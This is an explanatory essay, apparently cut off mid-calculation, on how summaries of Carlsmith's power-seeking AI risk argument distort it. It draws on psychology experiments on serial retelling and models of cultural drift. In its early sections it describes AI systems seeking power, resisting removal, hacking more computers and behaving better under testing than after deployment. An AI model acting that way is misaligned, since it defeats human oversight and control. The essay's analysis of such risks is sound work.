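# How alignment arguments distort when repeatedly condensed by people and language models

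## What counts as distorting an argument, and what is just shortening it?

AI alignment is the problem of building AI systems that pursue what people intend. An alignment argument is a chain of premises, with evidence, about whether advanced AI systems will do so and what follows if they do not. Some of these arguments fill a book or a very long report, and most people encounter them only as condensations, meaning any restatement in fewer words, such as a news story, a forum summary, a slogan, or an abstract written by a language model. Often the writer of a condensation has seen only an earlier condensation. Every condensation is useful because it leaves something out, so judging whether it distorts the argument requires a standard other than length. A workable standard is whether the short version still supports the same conclusion at the same strength.

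Misalignment is narrower than malfunction. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Joseph Carlsmith (2022) calls behaviour misaligned when the designers did not intend it and it arises from a problem with the system's objectives. A program that misjudges a share price while trying to make money on the stock market is therefore just incompetent. Carlsmith compares incompetence to an employee giving a bad presentation, and misalignment to an employee stealing from the company. Most misalignment would not threaten humanity. A misaligned controller for an electrical grid, for example, might only cut off one of two towns in certain storms. Carlsmith worries about power-seeking, which he defines as active efforts by a system to gain and keep power in ways its designers did not intend. The grid controller would be seeking power if it hacked into more computers or resisted attempts to remove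 its control of the grid.

### The parts of an argument

Specialists call the link between misalignment and power-seeking instrumental convergence. Power is useful for nearly any objective, so a system that plans ahead in pursuit of the wrong objective will, other things equal, have an incentive to acquire some. As evidence, Carlsmith cites an experiment in which OpenAI trained two teams of AI players at hide-and-seek. The players learned to take control of the blocks and ramps in their simulated world, although OpenAI rewarded them only for staying out of sight or for spotting the other team. If a summary writer cuts this link, the premises about misalignment and power-seeking remain, but the reader has no reason to think that one leads to the other.

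The phrase "other things equal" is also part of the argument, as are other short phrases that are cut early when space is limited. A hedge limits how certain a claim is ("may", "we estimate"). A qualifier limits where the claim applies ("in this test"). A condition states what has to hold before the claim does. *Artificial Intelligence* (Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini, 2024), a review of two arguments for catastrophic risk, summarizes the power-seeking argument in one sentence, which says that under certain assumptions, advanced AI systems are likely to seek power dangerously in pursuit of their goals. Removing "under certain assumptions" turns this conditional claim into a forecast, and removing "likely" as well turns the forecast into a certainty, which is much harder to defend.

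Probabilities and attribution are two more parts of an argument that are easy to overlook. Probabilities show how much weight the author puts on each premise. Attribution shows who made a claim and when, and the date matters because authors change their minds, as Carlsmith did.

### Carlsmith's six premises

Carlsmith's argument concerns what he calls APS systems, which have advanced capability (they outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring real power, such as scientific research or hacking), agentic planning (they make and carry out plans in pursuit of objectives) and strategic awareness (their plans draw on a reasonably accurate picture of what gaining power over people would achieve). He asks whether six premises will all be true by 2070, and gives each a probability that assumes the earlier ones hold. The last column of the table, which is not from Carlsmith, gives the product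 a reader would reach if a summary left out that row's premise and kept the other five figures unchanged.

| Premise, by 2070 | Probability, given the earlier premises | Running product | Product without this premise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Building APS systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 65% | 7.9% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% | 6.4% |
| 3. APS systems that would not seek power in misaligned ways once deployed are much harder to build than ones that would, but which still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 20.8% | 12.8% |
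| 4. Some deployed systems seek power in misaligned ways, with damage above $1 trillion | 65% | 13.5% | 7.9% |
| 5. Some of this power-seeking grows until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5.4% | 12.8% |
| 6. That disempowerment is an existential catastrophe, an event that drastically reduces the value of humanity's possible futures | 95% | 5.1% | 5.4% |

The full product is 0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95, or about 5%. Carlsmith asked readers to hold the numbers "very lightly". When he used low-end and high-end figures for the premises, the result ranged from about 1% to about 40%. His central estimate also moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood and what he had in mind. He would also have added a percentage point or two for power-seeking catastrophes that do not fit all six premises.

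Carlsmith first made the report public in April 2021 with an estimate of 5%, and in May 2022 he added a note raising it to above 10%. In a May 2023 essay, he explained that he had soon come to think 5% was too low. He had given APS systems a 65% chance of arriving by 2070, so a 5% overall risk implied a risk of only about 8% if they did arrive (5.1 divided by 65), and so about 92% confidence that humanity would come through. He did not expect to feel that safe facing a machine that was better than people at science, strategy and persuasion. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, from November 2025, he gave a "double-digit" probability that the technology of companies like Anthropic destroys the entire future of the human species. That statement has no end date and is not confined to power-seeking, so a writer who presents "5%, then over 10%, then double digits" as one rising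 series is joining claims about different things.

### Omission, sharpening and invention

A short version can fail the test in three ways. Omission drops a premise, condition, hedge, number or source from the original. Sharpening makes a claim stronger, broader, more certain or more vivid. Invention adds a new claim, cause or detail.

Omission alone is little evidence of distortion, because every summary leaves something out. *Power-seeking AI and existential risk*, a short version on the Effective Altruism Forum, opens with a paragraph that lists none of the six premises. The paragraph does explain that Carlsmith split the risk into steps, multiplied their probabilities to get roughly 5% by 2070, and raised this to over 10% a year later. It preserves both the conclusion and its strength. The forum post *Summary* reduces the argument to three events but keeps the most important point, that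 Carlsmith puts the chance of all three happening by 2070 at more than 10%.

In an appendix to *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith shortens his own six-premise argument to three premises: APS systems become feasible (65%), building safe ones is much harder than building attractive unsafe ones (35%), and the unsafe ones disempower people on a catastrophic scale (20%). The product is 4.6%, which he rounds to 5%, the same figure as for the full argument. To compensate for dropping the premise about incentives, he lowered the probability of the premise about difficulty from 40% to 35%, because without strong incentives to build APS systems, an unsafe one would be less likely to look worth deploying. If he had deleted the incentives premise and left the other five probabilities unchanged, the result would have risen to 6.4%.

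If a summary writer makes no such adjustment and drops the third of the six premises, about how hard safe systems are to build, every remaining sentence is still accurate. This premise is easy to lose because its wording is the most awkward. But the remaining figures multiply to 12.8%, two and a half times Carlsmith's result, because omitting the premise treats it as certain when Carlsmith thought it less likely than not. Even a reader who never multiplies the figures is misled, because the summary goes straight from AI being powerful and companies wanting it to AI seeking power.

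Omitting a premise can distort an argument even when it barely changes the final probability. Dropping the last premise raises the product only from 5.1% to 5.4%, but that premise contains the argument's one judgement of value. Carlsmith notes that someone optimistic about the future that such AI systems would create could reject it. A summary that leaves it out hides a step that a reader might reasonably reject.

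Sharpening often comes from quoting a conditional figure as if it were unconditional. "Carlsmith puts the chance that AI disempowers humanity at 40%" gives the right number but omits the condition that misaligned systems have already done more than a trillion dollars of damage. The unconditional figure is 5.4%. Dropping a qualifier can also make an argument sound more reassuring. Because Carlsmith gives premise 3 a probability of 40%, someone could report that he thinks alignment will probably not be so hard, at 60%. But Carlsmith separates full alignment, where a system would not misbehave on any physically possible input, from practical alignment, where it does not misbehave on the inputs it will in fact receive. He expected full alignment to be very difficult. His 40% is about how hard practical alignment is compared with building unsafe systems that still look attractive.

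Invention can be hard to spot, since an invented sentence may sound just like the rest. Pablo Stafforini's website has an abstract, labelled as AI-generated, of Carlsmith (2021), *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*. According to the abstract, Carlsmith calls an AI system power-seeking if it deliberately pursues goals that could have large and long-lasting effects. His definition in the report is about gaining and keeping power in ways designers did not intend. By the abstract's definition, a well-behaved system for eradicating malaria would count as power-seeking. The abstract also omits the 5% figure and the 2070 date, and says instead that the probability is "currently low", though still high enough to warrant serious concern. Carlsmith called it "disturbingly substantive". Here an omission led to an invention, since the missing number was replaced with "low", a judgment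 Carlsmith did not make.

A writer can reword a claim without inventing one, as long as they disclose the change. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI via Misaligned Power-Seeking* (2023) uses its own set of claims, one of which is that some AI systems will be aware that they are AI systems and know whether they are in training or in use. This differs quite a bit from Carlsmith's strategic awareness. But an appendix lists the paper's claims beside Carlsmith's, with a note that the two sets are closely related but not identical, so anyone who reads it will know the new wording isn't Carlsmith's.

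### How a short version can make an argument look weaker

A bad summary can make an argument look weaker than it is by leaving out the step that answers the obvious objection. This can do as much harm as exaggeration, which is often what people in this field have in mind when they worry about distortion.

If the whole argument is shortened to "advanced AI will want to take over", a reader will naturally reply that machines have no lust for power and no reason to hate anyone. Carlsmith agrees that an AI system need not feel anything like hatred. His argument needs only the link described above, that power helps with nearly any objective, and the summary leaves it out. If the summary is "companies will build dangerous AI", a reader may object that dangerous products are bad for business. Carlsmith answers this objection in the clause about systems that look attractive to deploy. Decision-makers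 may misjudge how well they can control a very profitable system, the system may behave better under testing than it will afterwards, and some firms will be less careful than others. Without that clause, the argument seems to depend on companies being stupid. In both cases the reader rejects an argument that Carlsmith never made, and may reasonably believe they have answered his.

In August 2025, in a comment on *Epistemic advantages of working as a moderate*, a post on the forum LessWrong, Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on AI risk, cited Carlsmith's 5% as an example of badly mistaken moderation. He described it as involving "only an 80% chance anyone would even try to build agentic AI", which made the report sound absurd in 2025, when companies were openly trying to build AI agents. Another commenter called the description false as stated. The 80% belongs to the premise about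 strong incentives, not whether anyone would try, and APS systems are a much more demanding category than "agentic AI". The other 20% came mostly from the possibility that collections of specialised systems would do the valuable work, leaving little use for APS systems. Yudkowsky accepted the correction.

The commenter who corrected him also thought the report was wrong, and agreed with his main charge of what he calls the multiple stage fallacy, in which a writer gets a low probability for nearly anything by splitting it into enough steps and doubting each one a little. Carlsmith had listed this among the possible biases of his own method, and added that squeezing an argument into very few premises has the opposite fault of hiding how many things must be true for it to hold. Eli Lifland makes a related complaint in *Eli's review of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*. He argues that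 the report is framed around what it would take to avoid a catastrophe, when it could have been framed around what it would take to reach a state where catastrophe is extremely unlikely, and that this choice may lower everyone's estimates. These objections are serious, but they concern whether the argument is right, not whether a summary distorts it. A summary that preserves all six premises also preserves any bias in their framing, and critics need such a summary to judge the argument itself.

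Unlike a bare total, the list of premises also lets other people put in their own numbers. Rohin Shah did so in the Alignment Newsletter before looking at Carlsmith's. He got 3%, then decided he had given too low a probability to the premise about high-impact power-seeking and moved to about 4%. He attributed most of the remaining gap to his greater optimism about remedies. Someone who had heard only "5%" could disagree with it but couldn't tell which premises they disagreed with.

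Authors sometimes leave out the premises on purpose. In *Shorter version of report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, Carlsmith announced an edit less than half as long as the original, then offered a passage from its conclusion as an "even shorter version". The opening lines of that passage compare advanced AI to a second advanced species that people may be unable to control. They convey the worry but include no premises or probabilities, so a reader who saw only those lines could not tell whether Carlsmith put the risk at 5% or 50%. The lines are fine as a statement of concern, but they become a distortion if the next writer presents them as the argument.

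### One summary and a chain of summaries

Each short version so far could be checked against the full report. In a transmission chain, each person or model sees only the previous version and produces the next one, so nobody after the first writer can check anything against the source.

Take the AI-generated abstract again and imagine two further steps. A second writer, who has only the abstract, reports that a 2021 study found the risk from power-seeking AI to be low but worth taking seriously. That is a fair account of what the writer had to go on. A third, short of space, writes that research has found the risk to be low. This is sharper than the line before it, though not by much, and an editor comparing the two might let it pass. Set beside Carlsmith's report, the third version has lost the date, the number, the later increase and the author's alarm, and it has acquired a verdict that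 he never gave. The test therefore has to run from the last version back to the original. Comparing neighbours is not enough, because each small step can look acceptable while the sum of them does not. (How to score such a comparison is a practical problem of its own.)

Omissions and errors are also harder to correct in a chain of summaries than in separate ones. If ten people each summarise Carlsmith's report directly, they will leave out different things, so a reader with all ten summaries could reconstruct most of the argument and notice where one of them had gone wrong. In a chain of ten, the last eight people never see what the second person drops. They can replace it only by guessing, and if their guesses tend to err in the same direction, more retelling will move the argument further from the original.

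## What do people change when they retell something one after another?

Psychologists have studied transmission chains of people for about a century. Frederic Bartlett described the best-known ones in his book *Remembering* (1932). He gave someone a passage to read and later asked them to write it down from memory. A second person read that version and wrote down what they remembered, a third read the second person's version, and so on. Bartlett called this serial reproduction. He later said he got the idea from the mathematician Norbert Wiener, who had mentioned a parlour game called Russian Scandal.

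Bartlett also studied how one person's memory changes over time, using repeated reproduction, in which the person recalls the same passage several times over days, months or years. People often confuse this method with serial reproduction, partly because he used the same story for both, but serial reproduction is closer to a summary of a summary.

The story was "The War of the Ghosts", a Native American folk tale of 328 words. Two young men go to a river to hunt seals, and strangers in a canoe ask them to join a war party. One refuses because he might be killed and his relatives do not know where he is. The other goes and hears a warrior say that this young man has been hit, but he feels nothing and concludes that his companions are ghosts. He gets home and tells everyone what happened. At sunrise something black comes out of his mouth and he dies. Bartlett picked the tale because he expected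 readers from a very different culture to change it a good deal.

In one chain that he printed, the ghosts and the black thing play no part in the tenth version. The man dies of a wound from an ordinary fight. His friend now refuses to go because he has an old mother at home who depends on him. A reteller invented the mother, who gives the friend a more familiar reason for staying behind.

Bartlett also found that arguments shrank to "a bald expression of conventional opinion". He expected a newspaper report of a cricket match to be retold more accurately, because nearly all his subjects had been to English public schools and followed sport keenly, but they made almost every error possible.

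The psychologists Gordon Allport and Leo Postman ran a spoken version for *The Psychology of Rumor*, published in the late 1940s. One person described a picture to someone who could not see it, who passed the description on to a third, and so on. They named three kinds of change. In levelling, the account gets shorter as details drop out, and about 70% of the details were gone after five or six tellings. In sharpening, the remaining details become more prominent. This sense is narrower than the one used for Carlsmith's argument, where sharpening means that a claim becomes stronger, but a detail without its context can easily look like a stronger claim. In assimilation, tellers change what is left to fit their expectations and prejudices. One picture showed a white man holding a razor while talking to a Black man on a train, and in more than half the chains, someone at some point said the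 Black man was holding the razor.

### How well the early results have held up

Bartlett published examples with commentary but measured little, and later researchers had trouble getting the same results. Bergman and Roediger (1999), in *Can Bartlett's repeated reproduction experiments be replicated?*, noted that nobody had replicated his repeated reproduction findings. They followed his procedure closely, asking people to read "The War of the Ghosts" and write it down 15 minutes later and again after a week. After six months, they retested as many of these people as they could find. People forgot more of the story as time passed, a growing share of what they wrote was distorted, and at long delays they added statements that were not in the original. Timing seems to explain much of the earlier disagreement. Wheeler and Roediger, in *Disparate Effects of Repeated Testing*, compared Bartlett's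 declining recall with older experiments in which repeated testing had improved recall, and found that the difference came mainly from the interval between tests.

That replication concerns single memories. *Bartlett revisited* (2014) is more useful for chains because it directly compared one person's repeated recall with recall passed from person to person. It used lists of related words that left out an obvious one, such as a list with "bed", "rest" and "dream" but not "sleep". People often remember the missing word anyway. The number of correct words stayed the same when one person recalled a list several times, but fell sharply when the list passed from person to person. The number of false words held steady under both methods, so they made up a growing share of what the chains passed on. If one person recalls ten real words and one false one, and a later person recalls four real words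 and the same false one, the error rate rises from one word in eleven to one in five without anyone adding a new error. Word lists have no plot or premises, so the experiment cannot show how an argument would fare, but the error rate would rise in the same way in a summary that kept an early mistake while losing the correct material around it.

Bartlett's claim that versions drift towards something familiar has less support. His most reprinted illustration is a series of drawings in which a vaguely face-like figure, captioned "portrait d'homme" (portrait of a man), becomes an ordinary face within a few copies. In *Bartlett's schema theory* (2012), Carbon and Albrecht first checked that the drawings do become more face-like. Seven students rated the first six copies, without the caption, on a seven-point scale of likeness to a face, and the average rose from 3.0 to 6.6. Carbon and Albrecht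 then tried to produce the same drift in five experiments with 274 participants in total, but never did. In the largest, a serial reproduction experiment with 177 students, the drawings became less like faces, with the average falling from 4.0 to 3.3 over six rounds.

One possible reason for the lack of drift is that the students had stopped copying the caption, which appeared on only 13 of 498 drawings. So in the next experiment Carbon and Albrecht told 36 students to draw "the face" they had seen. Most of them copied the caption, but there was still no drift. That experiment had just one chain for each starting picture, and the last two experiments had only six and two participants, so these failures are weaker evidence than the failure in the first serial experiment. Other experiments have found attractors, which are forms that versions move towards from many starting points. But Bartlett's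 drawings are a single chain, chosen because it was striking, so they are poor evidence of what chains usually do.

If people retelling a story change unfamiliar material to fit what they know, they should change familiar material less. *The serial reproduction of an urban myth* (2022) tested this on 80 psychology students in 16 chains of five. Every student read and rewrote both "The War of the Ghosts" and "The Vanishing Hitchhiker", an American legend about a girl who disappears from the back seat of a car and turns out to have died almost two years before. Half the chains wrote as if for a police officer, with instructions to be exact and leave gaps instead of guessing. The other half wrote as if for a friend.

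Students reproduced slightly more when the story was familiar or the imagined audience was strict. Averaged over the five positions in the chain, they reproduced 24% of the details of the familiar legend and 21% of those of the strange folk tale, and 25% of details for the strict police officer and 20% for the friend. The general themes survived better, at 64% and 55%. The familiar story had an advantage only when the audience was strict, and the strict audience's advantage in details had disappeared by the fourth person. The two stories also decayed at about the same rate, although Bartlett's theory might predict that the strange one would change faster. The paper presents this as a reason to doubt that serial reproduction is a good model of how cultures reshape stories.

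### How psychologists retold Bartlett

Bartlett's own theory changed as people passed it on. Ost and Costall (2002), in *Misremembering Bartlett*, collected passages from textbooks and specialist papers and concluded that the field credits him with the view that memory is inevitably unreliable. This reading had practical consequences in the 1990s, when people who doubted that adults could recover lost memories of childhood abuse cited Bartlett in support.

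But *Remembering* also contains examples of very accurate recall. A Swazi herdsman could give the exact details of past cattle deals, and a woman still knew two of the proper names in "The War of the Ghosts" ten years after reading it. Bartlett thought people remember using schemas, which are organised knowledge built up from past experience. Ost and Costall read his theory as predicting that people change material that fits badly with their schemas but can be made to fit, and keep other material more or less unchanged. In an unpublished 1968 paper, Bartlett wrote that he had never said literal recall was impossible, only that it needed special conditions.

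Ost and Costall think Bartlett himself was the first to distort his theory. His own summaries often leave out the qualifications and counterexamples in the body of his book, which makes for a better story. Later writers relied on the summaries. Most of the change therefore happened in one step, when Bartlett condensed his own detailed account, and the short version has been stable and hard to correct ever since. Johnston (2001), in *The Repeated Reproduction of Bartlett's Remembering*, also saw a close parallel between Bartlett's account of memory and what psychologists have done with his book.

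Ost and Costall overstate their case a little, though. They introduce one of Bartlett's summaries as a categorical claim that memory is always subject to distortion, but the passage they then quote says remembering is "hardly ever really exact". Their abstract says that much of the literature credits him with the insight that remembering "can never be accurate", but several of the textbooks they object to kept his hedge. One fairly paraphrases him as finding memory to be "hardly ever exact", and another says that "much of what we recall" is inaccurate. These textbooks did leave out the herdsman and the other cases of accurate recall, so a reader cannot tell when to expect accuracy.

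Writers have also misreported Allport and Postman's study. *Cite Unseen*, a 1987 paper by Molly Treadway and Michael McCloskey, showed that work on eyewitness testimony had presented the razor changing hands as a mistake by people who saw the picture. In the original study, those people described the picture while looking at it, and the razor changed hands further down the chain, among people who had never seen it.

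### Chains that pass on a risk

In *The amplification of risk in experimental diffusion chains*, Moussaïd, Brighton and Gaissmaier (2015) studied what people tell each other about triclosan, an antibacterial agent whose safety is disputed. This is closer to an argument about danger than folk tales and drawings are. The first person in each of 15 chains spent 18 minutes reading six media articles that took different views of triclosan. That person then talked freely with a second, who talked with a third, and so on for up to ten people. Nobody had to write from memory. Listeners could also ask as many questions as they liked, which addresses Allport and Postman's complaint about their own method, that the listener in a laboratory cannot cross-question the teller.

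The researchers counted 61 pieces of information across all the conversations. In a chain they present as typical, the first speaker mentioned 30. Thirteen of these reached the second conversation and three reached the last, all of them distorted. Later speakers added seven new pieces, two of which lasted to the end, so two of the five pieces in the last conversation had not come from the first speaker.

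No category of information lasted longer than the others, and the chains lost different things even though they all began with the same six articles. On average, 53% of the information in one chain was missing from another in the first conversation, and 87% was missing by the tenth. People in one chain ended up talking about Greenpeace protests, those in another about breastfeeding, and those in a third about damage to the environment.

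The overall slant lasted longer than the facts. Moussaïd and colleagues marked each sentence as positive, negative or neutral about triclosan, and found that positive statements disappeared faster than negative ones. According to their fitted curves, by the tenth conversation the number of negative statements had fallen to about 24% of the original, and the number of positive ones to 11%. Participants who thought triclosan more dangerous were more likely to pass on negative statements and drop positive ones, though the correlation was weak (0.25).

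The slant of a message also changed the listener's mind, and Moussaïd and colleagues described this with a simple model:

new view = old view + *s* × (slant of the message − old view)

A view runs from 0 (not dangerous at all) to 1 (extremely dangerous), and a message's slant is the share of its positive and negative statements that are negative. The experiment gave an estimate of 0.45 for *s*, the strength of influence. So someone who starts at 0.50 and hears a message that is 80% negative moves to 0.50 + 0.45 × (0.80 − 0.50), or about 0.64. They then adjust the message towards their new view before passing it on to the next listener.

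When Moussaïd and colleagues simulated chains of like-minded people, the message moved towards whatever the group already believed, even if it had started by supporting the opposite. Retelling therefore does not always make a risk sound worse in the model, since a relaxed group would turn a warning into a reassurance. In simulated groups with no leaning, a neutral message could still tip strongly one way or the other through random changes. The people in the actual experiment were already somewhat worried, with views averaging about 0.65. (Almost none of them had heard of triclosan, so the researchers had asked about chemicals in food and cosmetics.) If arguments about AI behave in the same way, a report should become more alarming as it passes among worried people and milder as it passes among sceptics, but these chains did not test that.

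### Does seeing the original again help?

Jagiello and Hills (2018), in *Bad News Has Wings*, tested whether showing a later reteller the original source reduces distortion. They had 154 participants pass written messages along 14 chains, seven about nuclear energy and seven about food additives. Psychologists call nuclear accidents a dread risk, meaning one that people see as uncontrollable, involuntary, fatal and catastrophic. Food additives rank low on dread. The first person in each chain read four documents containing equal numbers of positive and negative statements. After the fifth person, each chain split in two. In one branch, the sixth person saw only the fifth person's message. In the other, the sixth person also got the original four documents.

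The documents did correct the facts. In the branch with the documents, the sixth writers distorted 20% of statements, compared with 61% in the other branch. New statements also made up 78% of their message, compared with 41%, as they put back material that the chain had lost.

The documents did not restore the balance. In the nuclear chains, the sixth person's message was significantly more negative than the first person's whether or not the sixth person had seen the documents, and the two branches did not differ significantly. Jagiello and Hills suggest that the fifth person's message influenced how the sixth read the documents, leading them to look for facts that confirmed it. This is plausible, but the comparison rests on seven messages in each group, so the test could have missed a modest effect of the documents on slant. The safer conclusion is that rereading the source fixed errors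 much more reliably than it fixed emphasis.

People clearly wrote more negatively about nuclear energy, the dreaded topic, than about food additives. Across all positions in the chains, 74% of the positive and negative statements about nuclear energy were negative, compared with 65% for food additives. People may well have brought some of that negativity with them, since nuclear energy was already a familiar public controversy. Jagiello and Hills also say in their discussion that negativity grew faster for nuclear energy. Only the nuclear chains became significantly more negative along the way, but a test of whether the trend differed between the topics found no significant difference (p = 0.62).

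Participants who rated their prior knowledge of the subject higher changed their opinions less after reading a negative message and, across the two topics, wrote messages that were less negative. Within the nuclear chains alone, however, the link between knowledge and what people wrote was not statistically significant. The strongest predictor of a message's negativity was that of the previous message.

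### A chain that accumulated knowledge

Retelling does not always lose information. Tessler, Madeano and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to solve complex tasks by growing knowledge culturally across generations*, put 80 people into ten chains of eight and had each person play ten simple video games, with only the controls explained. Players had two lives per game and then wrote a message to help the next player. The first players in the chains completed almost 20 levels in total across the ten games, and each later generation completed about 1.5 more on average than the one before. The chains learned roughly as much from a given number of lives as people who played alone with unlimited lives.

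The median message grew from two sentences to six over the chain. About 80% of the editing was addition and 20% deletion, and the players who did best made the most changes. Sentences in which players admitted not knowing something or described their own experiences became rarer. This did little harm in these games, since such sentences gave the next player no clear benefit, but in an argument about risk, "we do not know whether this holds" may be essential to the claim.

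Several differences from the earlier experiments could explain why these chains improved. The previous message stayed on the screen during play and was already in the text box when the player began writing, so anything players didn't delete survived word for word. Even when one player did badly, the next could often recover because the good advice was still there. Nobody had to shorten the message. Players earned a bonus based partly on how well the next person did. Above all, they could test the advice by following it, and they would soon lose a life if they followed a false rule about which blocks were deadly.

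The experiment does not show which of these conditions mattered most. Tessler and colleagues say they cannot tell whether knowledge would have built up if each player had started from a blank page. *Language and Experience* (2025) reports similar gains, with some setbacks, when computer models replaced the players over ten generations. Someone who retells an alignment argument can easily copy two of the conditions by keeping the earlier text in view and editing it instead of rewriting from memory. The check against the game is much harder to copy, because a reader cannot quickly test whether advanced AI systems would seek power.

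## Why do retellings drift in the same direction?

Retellings drift in the same direction only when some cause acts on most retellers in the same way. If each person lost or garbled details at random, ten chains of retellings that began with the same text would drift in ten different directions, which is roughly what happened to the facts about triclosan. Cultural attraction theory explains the shared cause mostly in words, and a mathematical model called iterated learning works out its consequences exactly for simple cases.

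### Rebuilding what one hears

The anthropologist Dan Sperber's cultural attraction theory, set out in *Explaining Culture* (1996), starts from the observation that people rarely try to copy what they hear. They work out what the speaker meant, keep what is useful to them, and later put it in their own words, filling gaps from what they already know. Claidière, Scott-Phillips and Sperber (2014), in *How Darwinian is cultural evolution?*, give the example of a student who corrects a lecturer's misspelling while taking notes. If the whole class does this, their notes will all have the same spelling instead of the one on the board, because the students all learned to spell the same way.

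Morin (2016), in *Reasons to be fussy about cultural evolution*, compares this kind of drift to a faulty photocopier that makes every copy a little darker than the original. If someone keeps copying the copies, the page eventually turns black. From then on every copy is perfect, and a visitor who arrived at that point would think the machine worked. In the same way, a hundred articles may state an argument in identical terms only because earlier retellings had already removed everything that retelling tends to remove.

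The theory calls the forms that retellings move towards attractors. In *Four misunderstandings about cultural attraction*, Scott-Phillips, Blancke and Heintz (2018) explain that attractors do not literally attract anything. They compare an attractor to life expectancy, which summarises many lives but does not cause any deaths. They call the causes of this movement factors of attraction. Some are psychological, such as what listeners expect or find easy to remember. Others lie outside the mind, and the word limit on a headline would be an example.

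A small model by Claidière and colleagues shows how this can work. An English-speaking community borrows the Latin word "data" and pronounces it either "dar-ta" or "day-ta". Each pronunciation reproduces itself at the same rate, so neither is better at spreading. But people who hear "dar-ta" often say "day-ta", because it fits English better, while the reverse switch is rare (the model sets the two rates at 4 and 0.1). "Day-ta" starts at about one utterance in a thousand, and after 40 rounds it settles at 86%.

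### Selective copying

Other researchers, including Robert Boyd, Peter Richerson and Joseph Henrich, give more weight to selection. On their account, people copy fairly accurately but choose what to copy or whom to copy it from. *If we are all cultural Darwinians what's the fuss about?* (Acerbi and Mesoudi, 2015) uses baby names as an example. Parents choose from existing names and pass them on unchanged, so some names become common through selection alone.

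A crude version of an alignment argument could become the usual one through reconstruction, in which readers turn careful versions into crude ones, or through selection, in which they see both and share the crude one more often. If selection is the main cause, a short and accurate version could spread by being more appealing than its rivals, but if reconstruction is the main cause, readers will rewrite that version too.

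Acerbi and Mesoudi knew of only one experiment that had directly compared the effects of retelling stories and choosing which ones to pass on. Eriksson and Coultas first had people retell stories along chains in the usual way, and disgusting details outlasted the others. They then let people choose which stories to read and pass on, without changing a word, and the more disgusting stories again survived better. The mildest material disappeared when people could only select, but some of it survived when they could only retell, so selection may have had the stronger effect in that experiment.

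An older model by Henrich and Boyd seemed to show that selection always determines which belief a population ends up with. In the model, beliefs about the moon ranged from "a being with intentions" to "a big rock", and mixed beliefs drifted towards the nearer extreme. If people had even a slight preference for learning from those near the "rock" end, the whole population ended up there, as long as at least one person started close enough to drift towards it. Claidière and Sperber replied that this result holds only if the preferred belief is exactly at an attractor (a belief that others drift towards) and nobody ever leaves an attractor. If people most admire a mixed belief, the population in the same model still ends up at one of the extremes. Similarly, readers could admire a carefully qualified argument about AI but pass on a simpler one.

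Attraction can also keep a tradition stable without any help from selection. Acerbi, Charbonneau and colleagues (2021), in *Culture without copying or selection*, simulated populations of items that changed a little each round. When the changes leaned towards one point, the population settled around it even though nobody copied accurately or preferred one item to another. (The first author is the Acerbi who had co-written the critique six years earlier.)

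How much copying and how much rebuilding one finds in a retelling also depends on the level of detail one examines. Acerbi and Mesoudi point out that people preserve the plot of Cinderella but rebuild its sentences. Similarly, readers who retell an alignment argument may reliably copy the claim that "advanced AI could be dangerous" but rebuild the conditions it depends on.

### Are attractors named only after the fact?

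If most people end up repeating "AI will want power", someone can always call that claim an attractor and then use the attractor to explain why people repeat it. Critics have called the theory circular for this reason since the 1990s.

Scott-Phillips and colleagues reply that biologists faced the same complaint about "survival of the fittest" and met it by giving separate, testable reasons why a particular trait helps in a particular place. A claim about attraction likewise needs an independent reason for expecting changes to go one way. They admit that one of their own examples relies on an after-the-fact explanation. It attributes the widespread fear that genetically modified food is unhealthy to people's intuitive ideas about living things, but the fear was already well known when researchers proposed this.

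Their better example is portraits. Psychologists already knew that people notice a face looking straight at them more than one looking away. Portraits should therefore have moved towards the direct gaze wherever painters became free to choose, and Morin found a gradual trend towards it in Renaissance Europe and in Korea under the Joseon dynasty. This is a real test of the direction of change, but it is weaker evidence about the mechanism, because the trend appeared both in what painters chose to paint and in which portraits became popular, and the second looks like selection.

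Buskell, in *Looking for Middle Ground in Cultural Attraction Theory*, objects that the testable part of such studies comes from psychology and owes little to the theory. Heintz, Blancke and Scott-Phillips (2019), in *Methods for studying cultural attraction*, largely concede this. They describe the theory as a framework that makes no specific predictions about individual cases. They say critics can refute a case study by showing that its psychology is wrong, that the cultural pattern does not exist, or that the psychology does not cause the pattern. This answers the charge of circularity for individual studies, but it means the general theory only suggests where to look.

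To show that "AI will want power" is an attractor, a researcher would have to measure what people expect before they hear the argument, predict the direction of change, and only then run the retelling chains. The prediction could easily fail. Carbon and Albrecht failed to reproduce the drift in Bartlett's drawings, even though an ordinary face had looked like an obvious attractor.

### A chain that returns to what people expected

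Models of iterated learning represent what people expect as probabilities. *Language Evolution by Iterated Learning With Bayesian Agents* (Griffiths and Kalish, 2007) studies how languages change when each generation learns from the one before, but its proof applies to any kind of belief. Each learner starts with a prior, the probability of each possible belief before any message arrives. The learner then hears a message from the previous person and uses Bayes' rule to turn the prior into a posterior, the updated probabilities. The learner adopts one belief by sampling from the posterior, so a belief with a posterior probability of 30% is adopted 30% of the time. The learner then produces a message for the next person based on the adopted belief. Griffiths and Kalish proved that as the chain grows, the probability that a learner holds a given belief approaches that belief's prior probability,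 whatever the first message was.

Suppose an argument has only two versions. Version A is the familiar one, "AI will want power". Version B is the original conditional claim, that under certain assumptions advanced AI systems are likely to seek power. Before hearing a message, every listener assigns a probability of 0.8 to the argument being version A, whether or not they think the argument is right. Speakers pass on the version they believe to be the argument 90% of the time and the other version 10% of the time. These figures are only for illustration.

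The first speaker holds B, so the first listener hears B 90% of the time. Bayes' rule then gives

P(A, having heard B) = (0.1 × 0.8) / (0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.2) = 0.08 / 0.26 ≈ 0.308

The other 10% of the time the message comes out as A, which gives

P(A, having heard A) = (0.9 × 0.8) / (0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2) = 0.72 / 0.74 ≈ 0.973

Weighting the two cases by how often they happen gives the share of chains that hold A after one step:

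0.9 × 0.308 + 0.1 × 0.973 ≈ 0.277 + 0.097 = 0.374

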